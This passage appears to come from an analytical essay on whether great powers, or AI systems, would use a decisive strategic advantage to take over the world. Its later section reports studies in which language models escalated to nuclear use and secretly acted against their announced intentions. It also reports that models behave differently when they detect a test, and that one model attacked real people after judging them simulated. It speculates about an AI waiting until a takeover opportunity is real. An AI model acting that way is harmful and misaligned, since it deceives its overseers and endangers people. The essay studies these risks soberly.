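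Probably no wording would have satisfied both governments. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke. Gromyko said some forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, and that he understood Truman would not give up his bombs either. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans saw Soviet troops as a threat to Eastern Europe while their own army was shrinking, and would not give up the bomb until there were adequate controls.

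On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted Baruch's main principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote had little effect because the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council.

### Why neither proposal succeeded

The United States did not threaten or fight a preventive war in large part because it lacked the means. In 1946 and 1947 it had a few dozen bombs at most and about two dozen aircraft to carry them, so an ultimatum would have been partly a bluff. It might have worked, because the stockpile was secret and Soviet leaders could have overestimated it, but the American officials who knew its real size would have been taking an enormous risk.

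A war would have done great harm even if America had won. Russell's strategists and the Harmon committee both expected that Soviet armies could advance into Western Europe, so the allies the United States wanted to protect would have suffered first. An all-out effort to build more bombs and bombers would have been much less terrible than war, but it would have been expensive. Truman was still holding requests for national defense to $14.4 billion in the budget for 1950.

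Moral restraint is harder to isolate. NSC-68, a secret American policy paper on the Cold War from April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". But it also made the practical arguments that an attack would alienate Western Europeans, that the Soviet Union would kill its articulate opponents in any country it occupied, and that a satisfactory international order would be difficult to create afterwards. The paper also dates from after the monopoly. During the monopoly, the Spaatz board wanted the country to be ready for "preventive or retaliatory action", so at least some senior officers had not ruled out striking first. Nobody in Washington had a harmless way to disarm the Soviet Union, like Bostrom's button, so the period shows little about how strong the moral objections were.

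Misjudgment probably mattered most near the end of the American nuclear monopoly. American military intelligence did not expect it to end soon. The navy predicted a Soviet bomb by 1965, the army by 1960, and the air force by 1952. Russell's strategists likewise told him in 1948 that the West would be in a better position in a few years and that Russia would still have no atomic bombs. If they had known that the first Soviet test was about 15 months away, waiting would have looked much riskier and there might have been more pressure for war, although the United States would still have been short of bombs.

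Misjudgment played a smaller part in the failure of the Baruch plan. If Gromyko was right, Stalin understood the American position well enough and rejected the plan because he wanted his own bomb. The United States could not make him sign. If it had been able to take over the world, it could presumably have forced him to accept inspectors, unless he was sure that it would never use its power.

### How the monopoly ended

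The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, about three months after the Harmon committee reported. The United States soon detected the test, and Truman announced it on 23 September. In response, officials and members of Congress took a new interest in the hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon, but the United States did not go to war.

The US nuclear monopoly ended after four years because the Soviet Union built its own bomb, not because anyone had defeated or outvoted the United States. An actor that holds back can therefore lose its chance to take over the world without deciding to give it up, and perhaps without noticing until it is gone.

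The United States remained superior after its nuclear monopoly ended in 1949. Its stockpile kept growing quickly, and the Soviet Union had few bombs at first. Bostrom allows that the United States may have had a decisive advantage for some time after 1949. This is plausible, because Strategic Air Command was in much better shape by the early 1950s. Moody describes it as the center of national strategy by 1953. The best opportunity may have come after the monopoly, when the United States had hundreds of bombs and the crews to deliver them, and the Soviet Union could not yet do comparable damage to American cities.

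If that is right, NSC-68 is better evidence of restraint than anything from the 1940s, because it rejected a surprise attack while American power was increasing. The date when a rival first gets a weapon would also be a poor guide to when an advantage stops being decisive. A bigger stockpile could make a takeover more feasible for a while even as the rival was catching up, and then make little difference once both sides could destroy each other.

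### One great power after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had much of what it had lacked in 1949, including bases almost everywhere and large forces ready to fight. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, counts more than 1,000 military facilities in over 140 countries. The American navy was larger than the next 17 ocean-going fleets combined, whereas Britain in the late nineteenth century had aimed only to match the next two. The F-15 fighter had won 107 one-on-one fights and lost none. The United States accounted for almost half of the world's military spending, and its military research alone cost about 80 per cent as much as China's entire armed forces.

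Scholars of international relations call a world with a single great power "unipolar". The word describes only how capabilities are distributed, so a unipolar world may or may not contain a hegemony or an empire, which are relationships of control. Scholars use these two words in various ways, but a hegemon usually sets the terms on which other states deal with one another, while an empire also controls how its subjects govern themselves.

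The distinction is much like the one between a decisive strategic advantage and a singleton, because it separates a state's power from its control over others. But unipolarity requires less than a decisive strategic advantage. A state can be the only great power because it is far stronger than any other state, or because only it can fight for long periods anywhere in the world. To meet Bostrom's threshold, it would have to be able to defeat all the others combined and keep them subdued.

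In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a debate about Monteiro's book, the political scientist Christopher Layne points out that people use "unipolarity" in two senses. It can mean the distribution of power since 1991, or the main aim of American strategy since then, which Layne says has been to remain the only great power. A country that works to keep rivals down might be enforcing a rule, depending on its methods, while one that merely finds itself alone at the top is letting events take their course.

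William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that American predominance would last for decades and would keep the peace. He thought nobody could hope to compete with the United States, which had the means and the motive to maintain security institutions that would calm local conflicts and limit competition among other major powers. Keeping the peace in this way is part of what people hope a singleton would do. Under American predominance, however, other states would cooperate because they found it worthwhile, and they would keep their own governments, armies and foreign policies.

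Monteiro agreed that the arrangement could last but not that it was peaceful. He argued that a weak state that quarrels with the only great power has no other great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The great power then has a reason to attack before the weak state succeeds. Monteiro thought this helped explain why the United States had fought so often since the Cold War. The political scientist Michael Beckley replied that the United States and the Soviet Union had also clashed with weak states regularly, and that a lone great power has less at stake in such quarrels. Either way, American wars in Iraq, Kosovo and Afghanistan are hard to reconcile with the idea that other governments accepted Washington as their highest authority.

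Monteiro concluded that military predominance "does not necessarily get states what they want". The spread of nuclear weapons is a good test of this, because preventing it was probably the nearest thing to a single rule that the United States tried to apply to nearly everyone. Plenty of states obeyed the rule, and Beckley noted in 2015 that no country had started a new nuclear weapons program since 1991. But India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. On the enforcement reading, a singleton has to be able to stop those who defy it, and the United States either could not stop these three countries or was unwilling to do what that required.

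### Why nuclear-armed rivals were an exception

Monteiro made one large exception to his account of American superiority, writing that other nuclear powers might be able to avoid defeat if the United States attacked them. Russia's conventional forces in the 1990s were much weaker than America's, but it had inherited most of the Soviet nuclear arsenal and could respond to an invasion by destroying American cities. As long as some of its weapons would survive a first attack, the United States could not dominate Russia without suffering unbearable damage.

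A decisive strategic advantage requires overwhelming force and opponents who cannot inflict unacceptable damage. In the late 1940s the Soviet Union could not inflict such damage on the United States, but the United States did not have enough bombs, bombers and soldiers to conquer the Soviet Union. By the 1990s American forces could defeat almost any army in the world, but several countries could retaliate with nuclear weapons. The United States may have met both conditions for a few years in the early 1950s, but it did not meet both in either of the periods when people most often describe it as supreme.

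On Monteiro's theory, nuclear weapons also helped preserve American predominance. A rising power with a nuclear deterrent already has a good guarantee of survival, so it may not build a military that can compete around the world. This holds only if the leading state lets the rising power grow richer and does not try to extend its military dominance into that power's region. The United States could therefore keep its military lead longer by letting other economies overtake its own. This is nearly the reverse of Davidson's scenario, in which a leader withholds its technology so that its economy can outgrow everyone else's.

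Beckley doubted that China would be satisfied so easily. Its leaders wanted things that the existing order denied them, including control of Taiwan, and nuclear weapons might make them more willing to fight limited wars, since neither side would dare to escalate. China's defense budget had risen by 170 per cent in ten years. Layne had argued since 1993 that new great powers would emerge, and by 2015 he was writing that the world "is (or, perhaps, was)" unipolar. Scholars may disagree about whether or when American predominance ended, but few would say that the United States turned it into permanent rule when its lead over other powers was greatest.

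Both cases support the modest claims that a very large advantage does not automatically turn into rule and that an unused advantage can shrink or disappear. They cannot show how often this happens, because they concern only one country, with elected leaders and a public that objected to long military service. That country also did not clearly have a decisive strategic advantage in either period.

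Neither case involved superintelligence, which might have removed several of the obstacles. The Truman administration was short of mechanics, aircrews and foreign bases, and it badly misjudged how close the Soviet Union was to a bomb. A government with superintelligent AI might be able to automate maintenance, fly without crews and know much more about what its rivals were building.

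## Whether AI could give a decisive advantage over nuclear-armed rivals

Several countries could have answered an American attack in the 1990s with nuclear weapons, so the United States could not dominate them. Strategists call this ability to retaliate after being attacked a second-strike capability. It depends less on how many warheads a country owns than on how many would survive the attack. If enough would survive to do unacceptable damage, the attacker can't take over the world, however far ahead it is in other ways.

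### What a second strike protects

The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters the Russian government considers vital. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example in an interview recorded in November 2025 for the 80,000 Hours podcast. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about a thousand times as large as North Korea's, but the two countries can't make it give way either. Winter-Levy said contests between nuclear powers depend less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will take greater risks. A country that outgrew the rest of the world, as in Davidson's scenario, might therefore still be unable to coerce a few poor countries that have nuclear weapons.

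AI might also provide ways to coerce a nuclear power without disabling its weapons. Winter-Levy thinks this possible, but he points out that sanctions, cyberattacks and propaganda have a poor record against nuclear-armed states.

A second-strike capability protects only what a country would plausibly fight a nuclear war over. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) note that the American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to make a nuclear threat believable. A country that got AGI first could win many wars of that kind. If the United States lost the race, they argue, it would lose the power to police the globe but could still defend its own territory.

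Hendrycks and colleagues call this limited advantage "subnuclear dominance". They call an advantage that also overturns the nuclear balance a "strategic monopoly", and only that would meet Bostrom's threshold. But subnuclear dominance might be enough to enforce rules on nearly everyone except the nine nuclear-armed states and the allies they would risk a nuclear war to protect.

### What would have to fail

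To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to defeat several means of retaliation almost simultaneously. Submarines are probably the hardest to defeat because the ocean is huge and noisy, radar hardly works through seawater, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. According to Winter-Levy, one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so if an attacker missed even one submarine, the retaliation might be too destructive for the attack to count as a victory.

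Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks that can move and hide. AI is good at picking out objects in large collections of images, so it could make these launchers much easier to find. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that even after a launcher is found, it may move before a weapon arrives to destroy it. Its owner can also add decoys, which don't require advanced AI.

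An attacker might instead try to disable the command systems through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to help, though he is very unsure how well they would work. Even if an attacker disabled these systems, the other side might still retaliate. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union had a system designed to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

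Finally, the survivors might choose not to retaliate, because firing back could not save their country and might bring a second attack. An attacker could hardly rely on this, and the British letters and the Soviet system make doing so riskier. Goldstein and Salib expect frightened governments to go further, by letting more people order a launch or by automating the decision. A desperate government might even threaten to set off its weapons at home and wreck the global climate. These measures would make retaliation more certain but also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

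### The argument from cost

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that expense, more than physics, has prevented a disarming attack. An attacker doesn't have to destroy every missile in its first strike if it can shoot down the ones that survive. But if a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the side with the missiles can keep adding more until the other side runs out of money. If AI cut the cost of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the rival would run out of money first.

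Pimpale expects AI-assisted research and development to make military hardware perhaps ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. That would not be enough in this example, because an interceptor would then cost the same as a missile. Getting the interceptor down to $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. These prices are only illustrative.

Pimpale also gives figures for two rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development and a little over 20 per cent on administration and sales. If AI did all this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of a tenfold saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale has some reason to expect this, since an instrument that satellites use to work out their orientation can cost over $100,000, mostly for engineering and testing, while its physical components may cost a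 few thousand. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but a tenfold saving across whole weapons systems is a guess.

The scale of missile defense needed against a major nuclear power is also daunting. Winter-Levy mentions talk of spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but certainly not Russia's. Cutting the cost tenfold would make that system affordable, but it still wouldn't stop Russia's missiles.

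The leader also has to keep its cost advantage during the years it takes to build large defenses. A rival four to nine months behind in AI would soon be able to make its own missiles more cheaply. Pimpale's argument therefore holds only if the lead is much longer than recent ones, or if takeoff is so fast that a few months are enough.

Cheaper and more accurate weapons might also weaken the moral objection to using them. Pimpale thinks a future disarming attack could kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which is "well within the range of wars nations are willing to start". Such an attack would be somewhat closer to Bostrom's button that disarms everyone harmlessly. But the lower figure assumes the attack works. A leader deciding whether to order it would also have to consider how many people at home would die if it failed.

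### Near-certainty without a test

An attack on a nuclear power has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear weapons, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | Practically zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

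In reality the chances are correlated, because one undetected submarine or one convincing kind of decoy could save many weapons at once. For the same average, this makes complete success more likely than in the table, but a failure could leave many weapons intact.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani mainly object that an attacker could not find out which row of the table it was in. It can't rehearse against the rival's real submarines, launchers and networks, and even a trial break-in to a nuclear command system could look like the start of a war. It could practice on a model, but the model's accuracy would depend on how much the attacker knew about some of the world's best-guarded secrets. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. To act on that, the president would have to believe that the AI had overcome every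 countermeasure, including deceptions that another AI had designed.

This argument gives a cautious government a strong reason not to attempt a disarming attack. The reason is weaker for an AI that could judge its own reliability much better than people can, though even that AI would not know about countermeasures it had never observed.

Strategists disagree about how close to perfect an attack would have to be. Most academics in the field think that if even 10 per cent of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that destroying the other 90 per cent would hardly matter. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy regards this as a political question that technology can't settle.

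The dispute makes it hard to keep Bostrom's distinction between power and intention. Two governments could have identical weapons, but one might accept losing two cities in exchange for control of the world while the other would not. If a decisive advantage means being able to win with acceptable losses, only the first government has one. Including political will in the definition, as Pimpale does, makes more sense here than for a harmless takeover.

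### A century of science in a decade

American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* reports that two scholars warned in 2006, and again 17 years later, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. Deterrence has held so far partly because each side had time to respond to the other's inventions. For example, the United States tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the Cold War, but never well enough for a disarming attack.

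AI could shorten the time available. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, so that the decade to 2040 brings a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of detecting submarines would be fifty years ahead of the level originally expected at that submarine's retirement.

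The example is not a forecast. Pruet and colleagues report that experts disagree about how AI will affect science. Some expect it to speed science up greatly, while others think it could even slow science down by helping researchers get good predictions from wrong theories. AI has already made discoveries in mathematics and physics, which counts against the most pessimistic view. But a detector has to work at sea, and experiments there may not go ten times faster even if theoretical work does.

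Faster science could also help the side that is hiding. Iskander Rehman, a defense analyst writing for the Modern War Institute, expects AI to improve decoys and deception as well as detection, so any lead may be "both fleeting and hard to assess in real time". That seems right if both sides have similar AI, but if only the attacker has superintelligence, the defender has to rely on simpler measures and the contest could be much less even.

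Winter-Levy accepts that a fast takeoff could open "windows of vulnerability", in which the leader's technology improves faster than its rivals adapt. The danger also depends on what improves, because rivals would notice if a country filled the oceans with sensors or built a vast missile shield, but might not notice if it got much better at interpreting data it already collected. Even then, the leader would need time to test its systems and change its military plans, and Winter-Levy expects this to take longer than the technical breakthrough.

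### Sabotaging the leader first

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country that fears losing its second strike would sabotage the leader's AI before that could happen. A rival that builds superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control. Other states therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case, and a government that understands this will not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

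*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes relations between the AI superpowers, because spying on AI projects and sabotaging them is relatively easy. A state could put its data centers deep underground, but construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still compromise it.

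The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, because nuclear retaliation follows an attack nobody could overlook, whereas sabotage has to come before the threatening event. Rehman, who does not discuss MAIM by name, doubts that governments would know when a rival was about to reach superintelligence. Even after American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, some senior officials didn't want to believe the test had happened, and a new AI would leave no such particles. Pimpale adds that sabotage works only if it comes early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader will already have trained very capable AIs. A saboteur therefore has to act while the evidence is weakest.

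Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections as well as spying. An AI inspector could examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project broke the rules, without revealing any secrets. They call this idea speculative. Such an inspector might work well at a known data center, but it would not find a secret one.

Another objection is that sabotage could start a war. Pimpale thinks that physical attacks on data centers or researchers probably would. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that physical attacks will probably be unnecessary. They want states to agree beforehand on a series of escalating responses, starting with espionage and covert sabotage. They also want states to develop better cyberattacks and build data centers far from cities. These measures should reduce the danger of misunderstanding. But if the milder steps fail, a government has to choose between attacking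 a nuclear-armed country and letting it finish its AI project.

Whether a government would really attack depends on how suddenly its rival would gain the advantage. Pruet and colleagues consider a race in which the follower will never catch up with the leader. If AI improves gradually, the follower loses more by attacking than by waiting, so its threat to attack is not very believable. If a small step could give the leader a decisive advantage, attacking may be the better choice. Winter-Levy notes that leaders may hesitate even then, because they know what nuclear war looks like but not what life would be like after another country won the AI race.

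MAIM is therefore most credible when states have lost confidence in their second strike, because a government that expects its submarines to survive can more easily tolerate a rival's superintelligence.

Sabotage could also cause one of the disasters it is supposed to prevent. Rehman warns that feeding false data to a superintelligent AI might damage the safeguards that keep it under control. The risk is greater with covert tampering than with cutting off a data center's power, though tampering is less likely to provoke a war.

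If MAIM worked, it would block any front-runner without creating a singleton, because each state would decide for itself when to act. But a state that could sabotage everyone else's projects while protecting its own could become a singleton by enforcing a ban on rivals.

Winter-Levy also doubts that a monopoly would bring the complete control Hendrycks has written about. Like Lukes, he cites Vietnam, where American military superiority did not bring victory, and he adds Afghanistan. These cases are good evidence that defeating an army does not produce a government that people obey. They are weaker evidence on whether a leader could stop disarmed countries from rebuilding their weapons, which would be easier than governing those countries.

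### Not knowing whether one has the advantage

Since nobody can test a disarming attack, a government could have a decisive strategic advantage without knowing it, or wrongly believe it has one. Horowitz describes how people often trust a new technology more than its performance justifies, and later trust it less than they should. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews trusted a system that misidentified friendly aircraft, with fatal results. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted repeating rifles that already worked well and kept their soldiers using slower muzzle-loaders.

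A government in the overconfident stage might start a war it could not win, while one in the distrustful stage might pass up a real chance to take over the world without ever knowing it. On Pettit's account of domination, a government that had no idea of its power would not yet dominate anyone. A government that suspected it had this power is harder to classify, because it could attack successfully but could not be sure that it would succeed.

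A government's restraint may therefore reflect doubt about its AI. Observers abroad could not tell a government that refuses on principle to attack from one that would attack if it trusted its AI, even after thirty years of peace. A better intelligence system could suddenly end the second government's restraint. Still, Rehman suggests that uncertainty on both sides may make governments less eager to strike first.

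The rival might also be the one who is mistaken. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* suggests that a rival might give in without a fight if it believed it had no chance, though announcing the advantage would also give the rival time to prepare countermeasures. If the rival gave in to a bluff, the leader would come to rule without having had a decisive strategic advantage.

### Responding to what the leader could do

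Rivals can't observe a government's intentions, so they have to plan around what they expect it to be able to do. Pimpale thinks they would respond before the leading government had finished building anything, by expanding their arsenals and preparing to launch as soon as they detected an attack. This would make a false alarm more dangerous. A government that never intended to attack could therefore make nuclear war more likely just by seeming likely to gain the ability.

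Governments might also do too little. Pruet and colleagues worry about a period of "false stability", in which expensive precautions seem premature because nobody knows whether AI will make them necessary. The followers would then be unprepared for a sudden advance.

A treaty would be better for both sides than war, but the leader, once stronger, might break it. Pimpale compares the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker, a thought experiment about someone stranded in the desert without cash. A driver will take the hitchhiker home only in return for payment on arrival. The hitchhiker has good reason to promise to pay but, once home, has no selfish reason to do so. One solution is to let the driver hold something the hitchhiker values more than the fare, such as a driver's license, until the hitchhiker pays.

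Similarly, a leading country could put military technology in escrow, to be released to its rival if the leader broke the treaty. The rival could then do serious damage again, which would reduce the leader's advantage. This might deter a slow violation, such as a gradual military buildup. It would do little to deter a surprise attack, because the rival would have no time to build weapons from the released designs.

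Verification has a similar weakness, because the country with the better AI is also better at hiding what it does. Pimpale proposes AI inspectors whose memories both sides could erase afterwards. Human inspectors from the weaker country would help at first. The weaker country would still have to trust that the leading country had not deceived the inspectors.

If the leader's advantage is growing, it can also get better terms by waiting, so a treaty has to offer it more than the present balance of power would justify. Pimpale thinks the weaker country should almost certainly accept, because later terms would be worse. That advice is good only if the leader's advantage does keep growing. The weaker country may refuse the treaty if it doubts this forecast, and may prefer sabotage even if it believes it.

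Limits on equipment are easier to check than promises about its use. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses so each would remain vulnerable to the other. Pimpale suggests that a new treaty could cap surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research. Rivals could count satellites fairly easily but would have much more trouble confirming what a data center was working on. Pimpale also doubts that a leading state would sign, because earlier arms treaties worked only when both sides gave something up. A leading state that did sign would give up part of its ability to attack, which is better evidence of restraint than a promise not to use that ability.

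## Simulated crises and stated commitments

Several groups of researchers have put language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in charge of imaginary countries to see how they behave in a crisis. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can watch an AI with a decisive strategic advantage decide whether to use it. The other available evidence is what AI companies have promised and, in one small case, what they did with a dangerous discovery.

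### Models in command

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which one model at a time controlled eight imaginary nations. For 14 turns, each nation chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, tended to escalate, often suddenly. The nations built up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. These models are now very old, and the experiment was about escalation in general, not what a nation does with an overwhelming lead.

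Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played one game against itself. On every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent could not tell that this had happened.

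Twelve games had a deadline that the players knew about, and nine did not. The results were very different:

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out the games that models played against themselves.)

GPT-5.2 came closest to having an advantage and declining to use it. In the games without a deadline, it had the stronger nuclear force, by 57 per cent to 43, but lost every time to the other models. It announced restraint and then practiced it, so its opponents learned that they could safely escalate further. Payne concludes that its nuclear advantage was irrelevant because nobody expected GPT-5.2 to use it.

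But this advantage was nowhere near decisive, since a rival with three quarters as much nuclear strength can retaliate. GPT-5.2 may not even have believed it was ahead, since it describes the balance as "nuclear parity" in one passage that Payne quotes to show its reluctance. In another game, Gemini claimed a much larger advantage, putting its nuclear superiority at 95 per cent, and expected GPT-5.2 to be afraid of it. GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear campaign the same turn, an accident escalated the campaign to all-out war, and Gemini lost.

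With a deadline, GPT-5.2 became far more aggressive. The highest level of escalation it typically reached rose from nuclear posturing to threats of an all-out attack, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. It never chose all-out war, though accidents twice escalated its actions to that level. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, which it did once.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from training in which human raters reward harmless answers. If so, the training set a high threshold for escalation without ruling it out. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this. Also, only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the change.

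This reversal resembles the closing-window scenario, in which a cautious actor gambles because it expects to lose what it has. GPT-5.2 attacked when it was about to be defeated. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage faces that danger only if its rivals are catching up, so the result is most relevant to leaders whose advantage is shrinking.

Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model ever chose one, even when losing badly. After a nuclear threat or strike, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time. If AI systems advised real governments this way, a leading power that expected others to yield to its obvious superiority might find that they did not, and would then have to fight or back down.

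### How much depends on the prompt

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on single decisions. In 76 of the scenarios, a nuclear-armed state faced a crisis and the model chose one of five responses. The share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these answers recommended threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

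That looks much more restrained than Payne's games, 95 per cent of which included tactical nuclear strikes. Part of the difference is that a game has more opportunities for nuclear use. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or about 31 decisions between two players. If each decision independently had a 1.9 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would include it. The rest probably comes from the setting, because a player in a long contest has something to win, unlike an adviser who answers one question.

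The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended them more often when the prompt added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

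Newer models are sensitive to prompts too. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, played a game about sovereignty over Greenland. All eight escalated more after a prompt primed them with coercion. They chose more often to posture militarily, apply economic pressure, use hostile rhetoric or leave the alliance.

In one of Payne's scenarios, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Claude, playing against itself, cited this warning on the first turn as a reason to press its advantage. On the seventh turn it cited the warning again and threatened a strategic nuclear strike, partly because it had nuclear superiority. Whoever writes the instructions for a government's AI might therefore strongly influence whether it holds back.

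None of these experiments gave a model a decisive strategic advantage. To test how a model would use one, researchers would have to let it disarm everyone at little risk, as with Bostrom's button, and then see whether it did so, whether it stopped after one use, and how it responded if its rivals began to rearm. Even then, the model might not believe the button was real.

### Whether the model suspects a test

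Rivera and colleagues told their models that their actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation. This framing would be less likely to fool a current model. OpenAI researchers compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar real coding work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in their reasoning in 57 to 84 per cent of test attempts, but in 5 to 24 per cent of the real cases. However, a model may suspect a test without changing its behaviour.

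Anthropic has looked for signs that the suspicion affects behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses an audit of the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 in which investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its words. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 per cent for Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

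A model that suspects a test can behave worse than usual, not only better. The OpenAI study measured how well models heeded warnings, and Infobae reports that all six did worse in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Models succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about heeding warnings, but only 23 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model in a war game might similarly escalate because it assumes that the point is to win.

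A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to its task by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in simulations as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real. By that standard, the nuclear strikes in Payne's games deserve some weight.

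An AI that suddenly found it could take over the world might well suspect a test, since its developers would want to know how it would act in that situation. It might then hold back until it was sure the opportunity was real, so its good behavior in the first days would reveal little about what it would do later.

### What the developers have promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI commits to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares its values, cares about safety and comes close to building AGI first. This promise is unusual because it would require OpenAI to give up the race, not just to use AGI responsibly if it won. But OpenAI decides what counts as "unduly" and whether a rival qualifies. It still competes with Anthropic, which many people in the industry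 see as the leader.

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the AI to refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power. Among the few things it says Claude must never do is help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power fairly and openly, and whether that power is subject to real checks. If Claude becomes persuaded that helping one group gain outsized power would be good, it should take this as a sign that somebody has manipulated it, which makes it harder for Claude to reason its way into supporting a takeover it believes is benevolent.

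Anthropic also asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. The Mythos 5 incident shows that a model can fall well short of its developer's intentions.

If the training works, Claude would enforce the rule by refusing orders to break it, whoever gave them. That could stop a rogue employee or a customer, but it would be a weak check on Anthropic's leaders, who can rewrite the constitution and train a new model on it. The January version also applied only to Anthropic's general-access models and left room for specialized models that did not fully fit it, which would interest a foreign government at least as much.

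No outside body has to approve a change to either document. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its legal purpose includes developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. It is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for neglecting such a mission. A court could side with the company, and people abroad who feared its power could not sue on these grounds unless they bought enough shares. Governments could make the commitments binding by law, but a government that wanted the power for itself could order a company to drop them. On the republican view, people are still dominated if those who made the promises can withdraw them at will.

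### A decisive lead or a shared one

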